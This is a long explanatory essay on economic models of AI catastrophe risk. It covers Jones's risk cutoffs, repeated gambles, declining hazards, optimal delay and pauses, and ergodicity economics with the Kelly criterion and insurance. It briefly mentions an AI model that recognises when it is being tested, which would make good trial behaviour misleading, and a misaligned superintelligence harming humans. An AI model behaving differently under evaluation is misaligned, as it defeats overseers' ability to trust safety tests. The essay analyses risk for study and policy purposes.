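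Correcting another omission strengthens the case for AI. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that much of this literature treats a world without further technological progress as perfectly safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, progress can lower total risk by bringing protective technologies sooner or by making society rich enough to want more safety. They find that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high.

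Counting AI's effect on other extinction risks could change Jones's results a good deal. If society faces a background extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a successful AI would remove it, the γ = 2 cutoff for an AI that brings 10 percent growth rises from 4.9 to 9.6 percent. The adjustment works the same way as lower mortality, and it could just as easily reduce the cutoff if AI made other dangers worse.

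*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by harsimony (2024), questions Jones's fixed birth rate because an AI able to double lifespans could surely affect births as well. When AI also raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the acceptable risk rises from 30 percent in Jones's version to 52 percent. The acceptable risk rises linearly with population growth, so fast enough growth would justify any risk, and harsimony warns that a society that repeatedly accepted risks up to this limit would ensure its own ruin. If the planner values extra people less as the population grows, the acceptable risk falls to 36 percent with a logarithm of population and 8 percent with a more sharply curved function.

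These results show that γ limits how much the planner values extra consumption but not how much the planner values extra people, which requires a separate assumption. The logarithmic version is flawed because its derivation sets today's population to 1 for convenience. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the present population is given no more value than extinction.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls these models indispensable but argues that consumption, utility or survival alone leaves out much of what would make life good in a world with highly capable AI. A planner could include those other goods in u(c). If AI damaged them, the prize would shrink and the cutoff would fall. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises Jones for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence will harm humans, and analyses what incentives it would have to help or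 harm them. Those incentives affect the size of δ, but not the stopping rule or the cutoff formula.

Jones concedes that the planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the death of 10 percent of the population, though many people consider extinction worse. One reason for a difference, according to Growiec and Prettner, is that people can partly offset their own mortality by having children, and extinction removes that option. Jones also leaves out the possibility of waiting while safety research lowers the risk.

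Modelling a single planner also hides disagreement about who should bear the risk. If γ = 2, someone with half the average American's consumption has a v(c) of 2.5 and would start the AI at any hazard below 4 percent a year, while someone with twice the average has a v(c) of 13 and would refuse a hazard of 1 percent. In an interview for SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones points out that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. He also cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

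Competition may matter even more than entrepreneurs' tastes. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that choose between speed and safety while racing to build AI with general human abilities. Once the market is large enough, the firms keep racing even though building such AI has negative expected value.

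## What happens to the odds when a gamble with AI is repeated?

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a major funder of effective altruism, about an imaginary bet with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of making everything disappear. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), Bankman-Fried says he feels strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral towards risk to social welfare. His main caveat is that the second Earth must be a real addition, not a planet that people would have settled eventually. Cowen asks whether playing repeatedly wouldn't end in nonexistence, and Bankman-Fried replies that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

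Suppose each round of the gamble has a 51 percent chance of doubling the number of Earths and a 49 percent chance of destroying them all. Each round then multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. Starting from one Earth, the expected number after ten rounds is 1.22, but there is a 99.88 percent chance that none are left and a 0.12 percent chance that there are 1,024. For a planner who values Earths linearly, playing another round is always better than stopping, so there is no best number of rounds. A planner who never stops is certain to lose every Earth eventually.

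This planner already multiplies the future by the probability of survival, which is where the 0.51 comes from. So survival weighting does not stop a planner with linear utility from gambling, just as it did not stop the one in Jones's model.

A planner with mildly curved utility demands better odds but is still willing to repeat the bet. Bostrom uses γ = 0.26 for years of life, a typical value in health economics. At that value, doubling a quantity multiplies its utility by 1.67, so the planner refuses Cowen's bet but accepts one with a 61 percent chance of survival. Because the ratio is the same at every scale, the planner accepts every round and has a 0.7 percent chance of surviving ten.

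A planner with logarithmic utility who is repeatedly offered a gamble to double consumption eventually stops, because each doubling adds the same utility while the utility at risk keeps growing. But the planner would continue if the prizes grew fast enough to double utility each time. Only an upper limit on utility rules out every sequence of prizes that would keep the planner gambling. In Jones's calibration with γ = 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so no prize justifies a risk above 14 percent.

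The curvature also has to apply to the quantity being gambled. Winning Cowen's bet adds a second Earth, and so more people, but Jones's γ does not limit the value of adding people. A planner who values each additional person equally would therefore take the bet at any γ.

### Are the rounds independent?

Cowen's bet has an independent 49 percent chance of ruin in every round. Risks from successive AI systems may be less independent, because the systems share methods, developers and flaws. The table compares three kinds of gamble that all carry a 10 percent risk in the first round.

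| Source of the risk | Chance of surviving 10 rounds | Risk in round 11, given survival | Chance of surviving 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent each round | 35% | 10% | 0.003% |
| One shared unknown, fatal or harmless | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Constant risk of unknown size | 47% | 5% | 8% |

In the second row, the technology is either fatal the first time anyone uses it or harmless forever. In the third, every round carries the same risk, but nobody knows how large it is. The figures use a Beta(1,9) prior, a spread of possible risks that averages 10 percent. This prior gives a 37 percent chance that the true risk is below 5 percent and a 13 percent chance that it is above 20 percent.

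Whether rounds share one risk or carry independent risks matters even to a cautious planner. With Jones's γ = 2, the planner would accept ten rounds that shared a single 10 percent risk if together they more than tripled consumption. The same planner would refuse to commit to even two independent rounds, each with a 10 percent risk, however much they raised consumption, because their combined risk is 19 percent.

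Survival lowers the estimated risk in the third case because dangerous technologies tend to end the sequence early. The Beta(1,9) prior works like a record of ten earlier trials with one disaster. Ten safe rounds extend the record to twenty trials with one disaster, so the estimated risk for the next round is 1 in 20. After n safe rounds, it is 1/(10 + n).

Before the first round, a planner can calculate that one in twenty of the possible histories that reach round 11 will end there. The planner needs only this figure to decide whether to continue at that point. The figure holds even though survivors could never have observed anything except survival.

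A record of safe use is weaker evidence when the next system differs from the earlier ones. Suppose five of the ten rounds use one generation of AI and five use another, and that safe use of the first generation reveals nothing about the second. The risk falls to 6.7 percent after five rounds, then returns to 10 percent when the second generation begins. The chance of surviving all ten rounds is 41 percent instead of 47 percent. If every round brings an unfamiliar system, the chance is 35 percent, the same as for independent risks.

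Some harms also take time to appear. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, which comes from scaling a technology up, from learning by waiting, which comes from time passing at a given scale. Ten releases in a month could provide plenty of experience without revealing a side effect that takes a year to appear. Later information may also change how we interpret earlier results. A model's good behaviour in small trials would look less reassuring if researchers later found that it could recognise a trial.

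In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company controls an irreversible technology and may care less than society about the harm, or gain more from success. The regulator does not know exactly what the company knows or wants. They prove that the regulator can get the best worst-case result with an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that changes as evidence arrives. Going slowly has option value because society can still decline the next step if bad news comes. The safe speed depends on what the regulator believes about the technology, so the model does not determine it.

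Tests can provide some of this evidence without risking catastrophe on each trial. In one of Bostrom's models, a new AI's risk of causing catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, and the AI fails each test with a probability equal to that risk. The average risk is 50 percent before testing, and a single pass would lower it to about 20 percent, even without any safety improvements. Such tests separate terrible systems from tolerable ones but are poor at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. A planner with bounded utility may need to know that difference.

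### Can a society survive forever?

If the hazard stays at 1 percent a year, the probability of surviving forever is zero. If it starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the yearly hazards (1 percent, 0.9 percent, 0.81 percent and so on) add up to 10 percent, and the probability of surviving forever is about 90 percent. In general, a society that faces risk every year has a chance of surviving forever only if its yearly hazards add up to a finite total.

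If the hazard falls so slowly that its sum over time is infinite, ruin is still certain eventually. This happens when the hazard is 1 percent in the first year, 1/2 of 1 percent in the second, 1/3 of 1 percent in the third, and so on. It also happens with the posterior risk of 1/(10 + n) in the Beta example. But ruin may take a very long time, and with the first of these hazards, a society has an 87 percent chance of lasting a million years.

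Trammell and Aschenbrenner build on this condition in the December 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. They begin with a hazard that depends only on the level of technology. If the hazard stays above some positive level however far technology advances, catastrophe is certain at any speed of progress. If it falls towards zero, speed can matter, because faster progress means fewer years at each dangerous level. For example, if the hazard is proportional to 1/A, where A is the level of technology, ruin is certain when A grows by a fixed amount each year, but survival is possible when A grows by a fixed percentage. If a dangerous stretch carries a 1 percent annual hazard and takes fifty years to cross, the chance of getting through is 61 percent, and doubling the speed raises it to 78 percent. Stopping halfway would leave society permanently exposed to the hazard.

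That argument gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall, so they add a planner who can buy safety. Technology A sets the most that society could consume. The planner lets people consume a fraction x of this and gives up the rest to reduce risk. The hazard is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1,

where δ̄ sets its overall scale. At first people are poor enough that the planner sacrifices nothing, and the hazard rises with technology. Later, extra consumption adds little and the future is worth more, so the planner cuts x and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, and compare it to models in which pollution first rises and then falls as an economy grows.

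Whether the hazard falls fast enough for its total over time to be finite depends on γ. When γ is above 1, the hazard eventually shrinks by a constant percentage each year, which is fast enough. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow, and when γ is below 1, it settles at a positive level. The planner balances the utility of a little more consumption against the hazard times the value of the future. When γ is above 1, the utility from a given percentage increase in consumption falls as people grow richer, but the value of the future does not, so the planner keeps reducing the hazard.

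In their simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year and the hazard today is 0.1 percent. The hazard peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. Slow growth has a larger effect in the long run. With these parameters, survival is impossible if technology grows no faster than the fifth power of time, even though technology would still grow without limit.

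The result depends on β being larger than α, which means that a society can always reduce its hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend this assumption partly by arguing that if it were false, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero, and the speed of growth would make no difference. That is a reason to study the case where β is larger, but it isn't evidence that β is larger in the real world.

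They also show that faster growth can be fatal when safety improves at a pace that doesn't depend on technology. Suppose the hazard is A/(1 + t)², where the denominator represents protective measures that improve only with time. Indefinite survival is possible if A grows like the square root of time, but impossible if A grows in proportion to time or faster. Growiec and Prettner consider an even worse case, in which an AI-run world does nothing to reduce existential risk and the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. If consumption grows at a constant rate, the hazard rises by the same amount every year.

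### How much of the risk can one generation remove?

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that writers often confuse the risk in one period with the risk over all periods. A small change in the cumulative risk may require a huge change in the risk per century.

Thorstad's example comes from a 2013 paper by Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years. That future holds 10^16 lives, so Bostrom reasoned that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. But for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting those ten million centuries, the risk per century must be below about two in a million. Thorstad notes that many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent, roughly 100,000 times higher.

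People today can also do little about the risk a million years from now. Suppose every century has a 20 percent risk. Humanity can expect to complete four more centuries, or five if this century's risk is removed entirely. The gain is exactly one century at any constant risk, because all the later gambles remain. If the risk instead falls to 0.01 percent per century after this one, removing this century's risk adds 2,000 expected centuries. The value of surviving this century therefore depends mostly on the risk in later centuries.

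Other dangers matter for the same reason. Thorstad re-examines a well-known estimate of the benefits of spending $250 billion to cut biological extinction risk by 1 percent. Under the estimate's most favourable assumptions about that risk, each year of life saved costs between 12.5 cents and $5. Including a total extinction risk of 20 percent per century raises the cost to between $50 and $200. If the program reduces risk only in the present century, the cost is between $250 and $1,000. These figures still compare well with those of many government programs, but they no longer look astronomically good.

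Thorstad's criticism of how people describe and use cumulative risk does not show that the quantity is meaningless. A policy such as a permanent treaty could lower the risk in many periods at once, and then the cumulative change is the right measure. Thorstad also largely sets aside the possibility that the present is unusually dangerous and the future will be much safer, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner try to explain.

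The two sides disagree directly on that point. Harris (2023), summarizing another paper by Thorstad in *Summary*, reports Thorstad's objection that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model made consumption drive existential risk, when the real source is technology. In the 2024 version, technology raises the hazard directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that this model withstands the criticism. It does answer the objection about consumption, but it leaves open whether governments will buy as much safety as the planner would, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that poor policy could reverse their result.

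### What counts as one round?

A modeller who multiplies survival probabilities must decide what counts as one round of the gamble. Gan uses the distinction between state hazard and step hazard from Bostrom's earlier work. State hazard comes from having a dangerous system in the world and accumulates with time, so a month or a year is a natural round. Step hazard comes from moving to a more capable system and accumulates with capability, so the round is a training run or some other advance.

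A product release fits neither definition well. If a company splits one large advance into ten small releases, the total gain in capability is the same. Assigning the original risk to each release would make the company look far more dangerous just because of its release schedule. Nearly identical models also share most of their unknowns, so treating their releases as independent gambles exaggerates the danger further. A major new training run is closer to a fresh gamble, because the resulting model may have abilities and motives that earlier models lacked.

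The choice affects what slowing down achieves. In the scenario that Gan and several related papers use, AI progresses from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months at full speed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the risk of catastrophe in this scenario at 75 percent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) attributes half of the hazard to states and half to steps. If the same progress took twice as long and nobody learned more about safety, the state hazard would double, the step hazard would stay the same, and the total risk would rise to 87.5 percent.

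Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a more general result for step hazard, which they call transition risk. If each advance carries a fixed risk and policy doesn't respond, speed makes no difference and only stopping reduces the risk. If doing many risky experiments at once makes each one more dangerous, slowing down also reduces the risk. But if a planner spends more on safety when progress is faster, acceleration may reduce the risk even in that case. They consider the overall effect of speed ambiguous.

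Regulators also need to know how many rounds a rule allows. Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project to cap existential risk at, for example, 1 percent per company per month. A company that stayed at the cap for 30 months would create a total risk of 26 percent. Five such companies with independent risks would create a total risk of 78 percent, about the same as in the full-speed scenario. A monthly cap limits the total risk only if the monthly risk soon falls well below the cap or the dangerous period is short.

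Even the 75 percent figure covers only the 18 months of the takeoff. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) counts risk the same way. Treating the 75 percent as the whole risk from AI assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the best experts. If a constant hazard continued afterwards, long-run survival would again be impossible, however well the takeoff went.

### What does a delay buy?

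Bostrom likens launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The surgery happens only once, and the patient may die while waiting for a better surgeon. In his model, people alive today die at a rate of about 2.5 percent a year, and a successful launch would cut that to about 0.07 percent. Waiting is worthwhile as long as safety research lowers the risk of the launch quickly enough to make up for the deaths in the meantime.

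With those mortality rates, no discounting and a 50 percent initial launch risk, the delay that maximises life expectancy depends on how fast the risk falls.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The longest delays are justified when research progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is slow, waiting leads to more deaths and brings almost no benefit, and if progress is rapid, most of the benefit of waiting comes early.

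A planner who cares about humanity's survival rather than existing people's lifespans would wait much longer, since ordinary deaths do not threaten the species. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs launch risk against other dangers to civilisation. If those dangers amount to 0.1 percent a year, and launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the planner should wait about 38 years, until launch risk is 0.9 percent. The paper calls it surprising how easily risks of a few percent could still be worth taking, and warns that selfish actors would accept more.

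Bostrom concedes that superintelligence may arrive through a series of deployments instead of one launch, but expects his conclusions to still apply. They apply best if the first success makes later deployments safe. If a successful launch were followed by a 1 percent annual risk of extinction from AI, the new life expectancy would be 93 years instead of 1,400, and the highest launch risk worth accepting would fall from 97 to 57 percent.

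In the models of a gradual takeoff, too, delay helps because it gives people time to learn. In the calibration of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a year of safety research at the usual level multiplies the hazard of every later system by 0.36. Quadrupling the share of computing power devoted to safety makes learning only 1.5 times as fast, so it is a poor substitute for time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that a twelve-month pause at the start of the takeoff would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, but nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. According to Gan, if research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can both keep the monthly hazard under the ceiling and limit the delay to a year.

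Bostrom would put the pause later. He expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they can study the actual system, so for many parameter values he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years. A late pause could still come before most of the hazard, because *Agreements Have a Clock* places three quarters of it in the last three months of the takeoff, but it would do nothing about the quarter that comes earlier. To match the 40 percent risk from an early pause, a year's pause just before those last three months would have to be about 1.8 times as productive, and more than that once the model includes the state hazard of keeping a stronger system running for the year.

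## Are time averages a better guide than expected values?

In Cowen's double-or-nothing bet, the expected number of Earths grows by 2 percent a round, but after many rounds there are almost certainly none left. Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory, thinks that gaps like this expose a mistake in the foundations of economics. He argues that decision theorists average over everything that could happen, when they should ask what happens to one decision-maker as time passes. He and several co-authors call their approach ergodicity economics. Critics dispute whether economists ever made this mistake, but the argument is obviously appealing when the decision-maker is humanity, which has only one history.

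### Averaging over histories and averaging over time

The ensemble average, or expected value, of a quantity is its average over all possible histories at one date. The time average is its average along a single history as that history grows long. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, calls a quantity ergodic if the two are equal. The share of heads in fair coin tosses is ergodic because one person who tosses a coin thousands of times will get heads about half the time, as will thousands of people who toss once each.

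Wealth can shrink over time even when its expected value grows. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads increases the gambler's wealth by 50 percent and tails reduces it by 40 percent. After one round the gambler has either $1.50 or 60 cents, an average of $1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But one head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a gambler who gets equal numbers of heads and tails loses about 5 percent a round.

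After 100 rounds, the mean is about $131 and the median is about half a cent. The gambler needs at least 56 heads to finish ahead, which happens in 14 percent of histories. Finishing above the mean takes at least 62 heads. Only about 1 percent of histories have that many, but they account for 98 percent of expected wealth. By 1,000 rounds, the mean has grown to more than 10^21 dollars, while the share of histories that are ahead has fallen to about one in 7,000.

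### Why compounding leads to the logarithm

Suppose instead that the gambler wins 50 cents or loses 40 cents each round, however much money the gambler has. Wealth after T rounds is the starting amount plus a sum of T changes:

W(T) = W(0) + x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T.

By the law of large numbers, the average change per round approaches the expected change, which is 5 cents. The change per round is ergodic, although wealth is still not, because it keeps growing. A gambler who chooses the highest expected change therefore also does best over time.

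In the original game, wealth is the starting amount times a product of growth factors:

W(T) = W(0) × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T.

The law of large numbers applies to sums, and taking logarithms turns this product into one. The average growth rate along a single history is

(1/T) × ln[W(T)/W(0)] = (ln r₁ + ln r₂ + … + ln r_T) / T,

which approaches the expected value of ln r. For this coin that is ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 = −0.053, a loss of about 5 percent a round. Maximising long-run growth therefore leads to the same choices as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth.

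Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility in 1738 to describe how much people value money. Peters derives the same formula from how wealth grows, without assuming anything about psychology. On this account, the same person will seem more willing to take risks when gains and losses add than when they compound.

Peters and Adamou (2026), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, extend this link to other utility functions. Their decision-maker picks the option that is almost certain to be ahead after a long enough time. They show that for a wide range of utility functions, some pattern of wealth growth makes maximising expected utility the best long-run strategy. Linear utility matches wealth that changes additively, and logarithmic utility matches wealth that compounds. A utility function with risk aversion γ matches wealth whose random fluctuations are proportional to wealth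 to the power γ.

At γ = 2, then, doubling a person's wealth would have to quadruple the fluctuations. Such an economy would be strange. Because utility has an upper limit at γ = 2, wealth would reach infinity in a finite time unless the modeller excluded such histories. With ordinary compounding, the time-average argument supports γ = 1 and gives no reason to adopt the higher values that produce most of the caution in Jones's results.

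### How much of one's wealth to stake

The coin is a bad bet for someone who must stake everything, but a good one for someone who can stake less. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of current wealth each round, the long-run growth rate is

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f).

Growth is fastest where the derivative is zero:

0.5 / (1 + 0.5f) = 0.4 / (1 − 0.4f), so f = 0.25.

This is the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. If a bet gains a fraction b of the stake with probability p and otherwise loses a fraction a, the best stake is [pb − (1 − p)a] / (ab).

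| Share of wealth staked | Growth of the mean per round | Long-run growth per round | Mean after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0% | 11.8 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% | 131.5 | 0.005 |

Expected wealth rises with the stake, so a gambler who maximises it stakes everything. Long-run growth is highest when the gambler stakes a quarter of their wealth and negative when they stake more than half.

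Kelly's rule is meant for the long run. *Hedging in Sequential Experiments*, a 2024 paper on betting as a form of statistical testing, cites Kelly's own qualification that if the game stops at a fixed time, the best strategy depends on how the gambler feels about going broke or making a fortune.

### How insurance can benefit both sides

Insurance is one of the most persuasive applications of the time-average argument. An insurer needs to charge more than it expects to pay out, so a customer who maximises expected wealth should never buy a policy. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought existing theories did not adequately explain why people buy insurance anyway.

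*Insurance makes wealth grow faster* (Peters and Adamou, 2015) uses Bernoulli's example of a merchant with $100,000 who sends out a ship. The voyage lasts a month and earns $4,000 if the ship arrives. There is a 5 percent chance of losing the ship, which would cost $30,000 to replace. For $1,800, an insurer with $1 million will cover the ship and the lost profit. The expected payout is 5 percent of $34,000, or $1,700, so the contract lowers the merchant's expected wealth by $100 and raises the insurer's by the same amount.

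If the merchant and the insurer repeat such deals and their wealth compounds, both fortunes grow faster with the contract. The merchant's growth rate rises from about 1.96 to 2.2 percent a month, and the insurer's rises from zero to about 0.007 percent. Any fee between roughly $1,730 and $2,040 would benefit both. The insurer can take on the risk more cheaply because the same loss is a much smaller share of its wealth than of the merchant's.

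Logarithmic utility gives exactly the same answer, as Peters and Adamou acknowledge. They consider their explanation more fundamental because it starts from how wealth grows, which an outsider can observe.

### What the rule implies about ruin

The result changes abruptly if a single claim could bankrupt the insurer. An insurer with only $30,000 would still expect to make $100 from the merchant's policy, but it could not pay for a lost ship. For a contract like this, Peters and Adamou calculate a growth rate of minus infinity, because a bankrupt firm has no wealth left to compound.

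Extinction gets the same score. Suppose that a year of using AI multiplies consumption by 1.1 if humanity survives and by zero if it does not. With a hazard of δ, the long-run growth rate is

(1 − δ) × ln 1.1 + δ × ln 0.

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and multiplying it by a small probability leaves it infinite. A yearly risk of ruin of one in ten therefore scores the same as one in a billion, although the average wait for ruin is ten years with the first and a billion years with the second. The two score the same because the time average depends only on the very long run, and a society that repeats either gamble forever is certain to be ruined eventually.

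Jones's planner also has logarithmic utility when γ = 1, but avoids this conclusion because death has a utility of zero, which makes extinction a finite loss.

Background risks such as asteroids and pandemics never disappear entirely, so the rule can never pick out an option with no risk of ruin. With a background hazard of even one in a billion a year, every policy has a growth rate of minus infinity. A society that bans dangerous AI and faces only this background risk is almost certain to survive the next century, while one that also accepts a 10 percent yearly risk from AI has a 0.003 percent chance, yet the rule scores them equally. Both will be extinct in the long run, so neither is almost certain to be richer, and Peters and Adamou's 2026 criterion cannot rank them either.

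The rule also fails when hazards fall fast enough for a society to have a chance of surviving forever. Suppose the chance of surviving forever is 90 percent under policy A and 50 percent under policy B, and survivors' wealth grows by 2 percent a year under both. Long-run growth is 2 percent in some histories and minus infinity in others, so neither policy has a single time average. To prefer A, the planner has to compare the probabilities of different histories, which means using the ensemble again.

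A planner could break the tie by minimising the hazard first and considering growth only when hazards are equal. That would rank the policies, but it would sacrifice any amount of growth to lower the hazard by one in a billion. Maximising expected utility instead allows a finite limit on that sacrifice. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much consumption their planner would give up to avoid various extinction risks. Even when a mounting risk is bounded at 0.000001, the planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it, especially if AI growth is fast and the discount rate is low.

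Judging by the median history over a limited period, instead of by the infinite limit, leads to the opposite problem. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, more than half of all histories are still free of ruin after 68 years, so a planner who looked only at the median would ignore the danger over any period up to that length.

### Can a society stake only part of itself?

The Kelly bettor avoids ruin by staking only a quarter of their wealth on each toss. Each tail then costs 10 percent of the total, so some money remains even after a long losing streak. *Hedging in Sequential Experiments* (2024) notes that proportional betting carries no risk of total ruin, although a few early losses can leave the gambler with too little to continue in practice.

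A society facing a risk of extinction cannot choose to stake only part of what it has. It could confine AI to a tenth of its economy, which would reduce the benefits and perhaps the hazard, but an AI that killed everyone would also destroy the other nine tenths. At the odds in Cowen's bet, the Kelly formula recommends staking 2 percent of the world, whereas the bet stakes all of it.

In Zhang and colleagues' main model, a bettor must stop playing if wealth falls to a threshold, and then keeps a fixed amount smaller than the threshold. They prove that in the continuous-time version, the best stake is always smaller than Kelly's, provided the amount kept is above zero. As that amount shrinks towards zero, the penalty for reaching the threshold grows without limit and the best stake shrinks towards zero.

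A society could limit how much it risks if some people lived beyond the reach of the catastrophe, for example in a self-sufficient settlement on another planet. Suppose that AI brings 10 percent growth, with a 1 percent yearly chance of destroying everything except the settlement, from which the economy then regrows. If the settlement holds 1 percent of the economy, long-run growth is 4.9 percent a year, compared with 2 percent without AI. If it holds a millionth, the economy shrinks by 4.3 percent a year. A planner who maximises long-run growth accepts the AI only if the settlement holds more than about 1/1,700 of the economy. A planner who maximised next year's expected wealth would value the two settlements almost equally.

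### Does having only one history settle the matter?

Peters's deeper objection to expected values is that they treat people as if they could share wealth with copies of themselves in parallel worlds. Some groups can pool outcomes in the actual world. For example, a company that insures millions of cars spreads losses across all of them, so its average claim is a good guide to what it will pay.

Even a small group can gain a lot from sharing. If two gamblers toss separate coins and split their combined wealth equally after each round, their long-run loss falls from 5 percent a round to 0.2 percent. Three gamblers who do the same gain 1.6 percent a round, and as the group grows, the rate approaches the 5 percent at which expected wealth grows.

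Humanity has no one outside itself with whom to share the risk of extinction. Countries can help one another after a local disaster, but sharing depends on some members gaining while others lose, and extinction affects everyone at once. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh also contrasts extinction with ordinary economic shocks, since output recovers after a recession but extinction leaves "no second act".

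This is a good reason to treat extinction differently from a loss that can be shared or recovered, but it does not support using a time average. A time average needs a history that continues, and ruin ends it. An infinitely long history is also as imaginary as a collection of parallel Earths. Before a gamble, people do not know which history they are in, so they still need some way to weigh the possibilities. Peters and Gell-Mann acknowledge a related limit when they say that their methods are "not developed" for a single coin toss after which the player drops dead. Their player dies whichever way the coin lands, while an extinction gamble ends history only if humanity loses, but in both cases there may be no later rounds to average over.

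Some effective altruists have nonetheless applied the argument to long-term risk. One proposal is to use expected values for one-off or additive decisions, and time averages for repeated decisions whose effects compound. This would rule out playing Cowen's bet repeatedly, but would still let a planner with linear utility play it once.

Supporters of the proposal also give the example of a funder who pays laboratories to study viruses that could cause a pandemic. Each grant may have a high expected value, but a long series of grants could make a disastrous leak likely. The warning is sound, but a survival-weighted model already accounts for this danger, because it treats every grant as putting the whole continuation value at risk.

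### Time averages in AI research

Recent work on AI has used these ideas mainly to train systems that make repeated decisions. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) reviews the problem for systems that learn from rewards, which developers usually train to maximise expected total reward. Agents trained with a standard algorithm to choose their stake in the coin toss learned to bet too much and lost money. Agents learned winning strategies when researchers rewarded growth in a transformed measure of wealth, estimated the growth rate from single histories, or trained them over many consecutive rounds. So far, researchers have tried these methods only in fairly simple environments.

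Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, use the coin to argue that general intelligence is impossible for machines because nobody can model the non-ergodic settings in which people live. Their argument is about what AI can do and has no bearing on how to weigh a risk of ruin.

Baumann and colleagues also describe a delivery robot whose choice is closer to the decisions in this literature. A direct route earns 90 points per delivery but carries a 1 percent chance that someone destroys the robot. A slower route earns 80 points and is safe. The direct route has the higher expected reward per trip, about 89 points, but a robot that always takes it will eventually be destroyed.

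The mistake here is to look only one trip ahead. On the direct route, the robot can expect to complete 99 deliveries and earn 8,910 points in its lifetime. The safe route passes that total after 112 trips, so it also has the higher expected value over the robot's whole future. If the safe route carried a 0.1 percent risk of destruction, its expected lifetime total would be 79,920 points, still about nine times that of the direct route. The time average would then be zero points per trip on both routes, because the robot would be certain to be destroyed eventually on either one.

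Maximising expected value can produce behaviour that looks like loss aversion. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026), a decision-maker maximises expected total reward in an environment where some states are catastrophic and permanent. The decision-maker has no built-in dislike of risk, but the best strategy gives losses extra weight that depends on the current state.

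## Are the critics of ergodicity economics right?

Economists were arguing against growth-optimal betting long before Peters gave it a new justification. Paul Samuelson, the best known of the early critics, wrote against it in the 1970s, and recent critics add that Peters misunderstands the theory he wants to replace. The critics are mostly right about the theory, but experiments on how people behave have supported Peters more than they expected.

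### Is the strategy that almost certainly wins the best one?

Given enough rounds, a Kelly bettor is almost certain to end up richer than someone who bets differently. Samuelson (2011) accepted this in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a reprint of a 1979 article written in words of one syllable. He granted that the Kelly bettor will very probably "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk", but saw no reason to give up those tastes.

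An example shows why. Suppose a gambler with γ = 2, whose utility is a constant minus 1/W, bets on the coin that adds 50 percent to the stake or removes 40 percent of it. A Kelly bettor stakes a quarter of their wealth, so heads multiplies wealth by 1.125 and tails by 0.9. This multiplies 1/W by 8/9 or 10/9. These factors average 1, so the gambler's expected utility stays the same however many rounds they play, and Kelly betting is no better for them than not playing.

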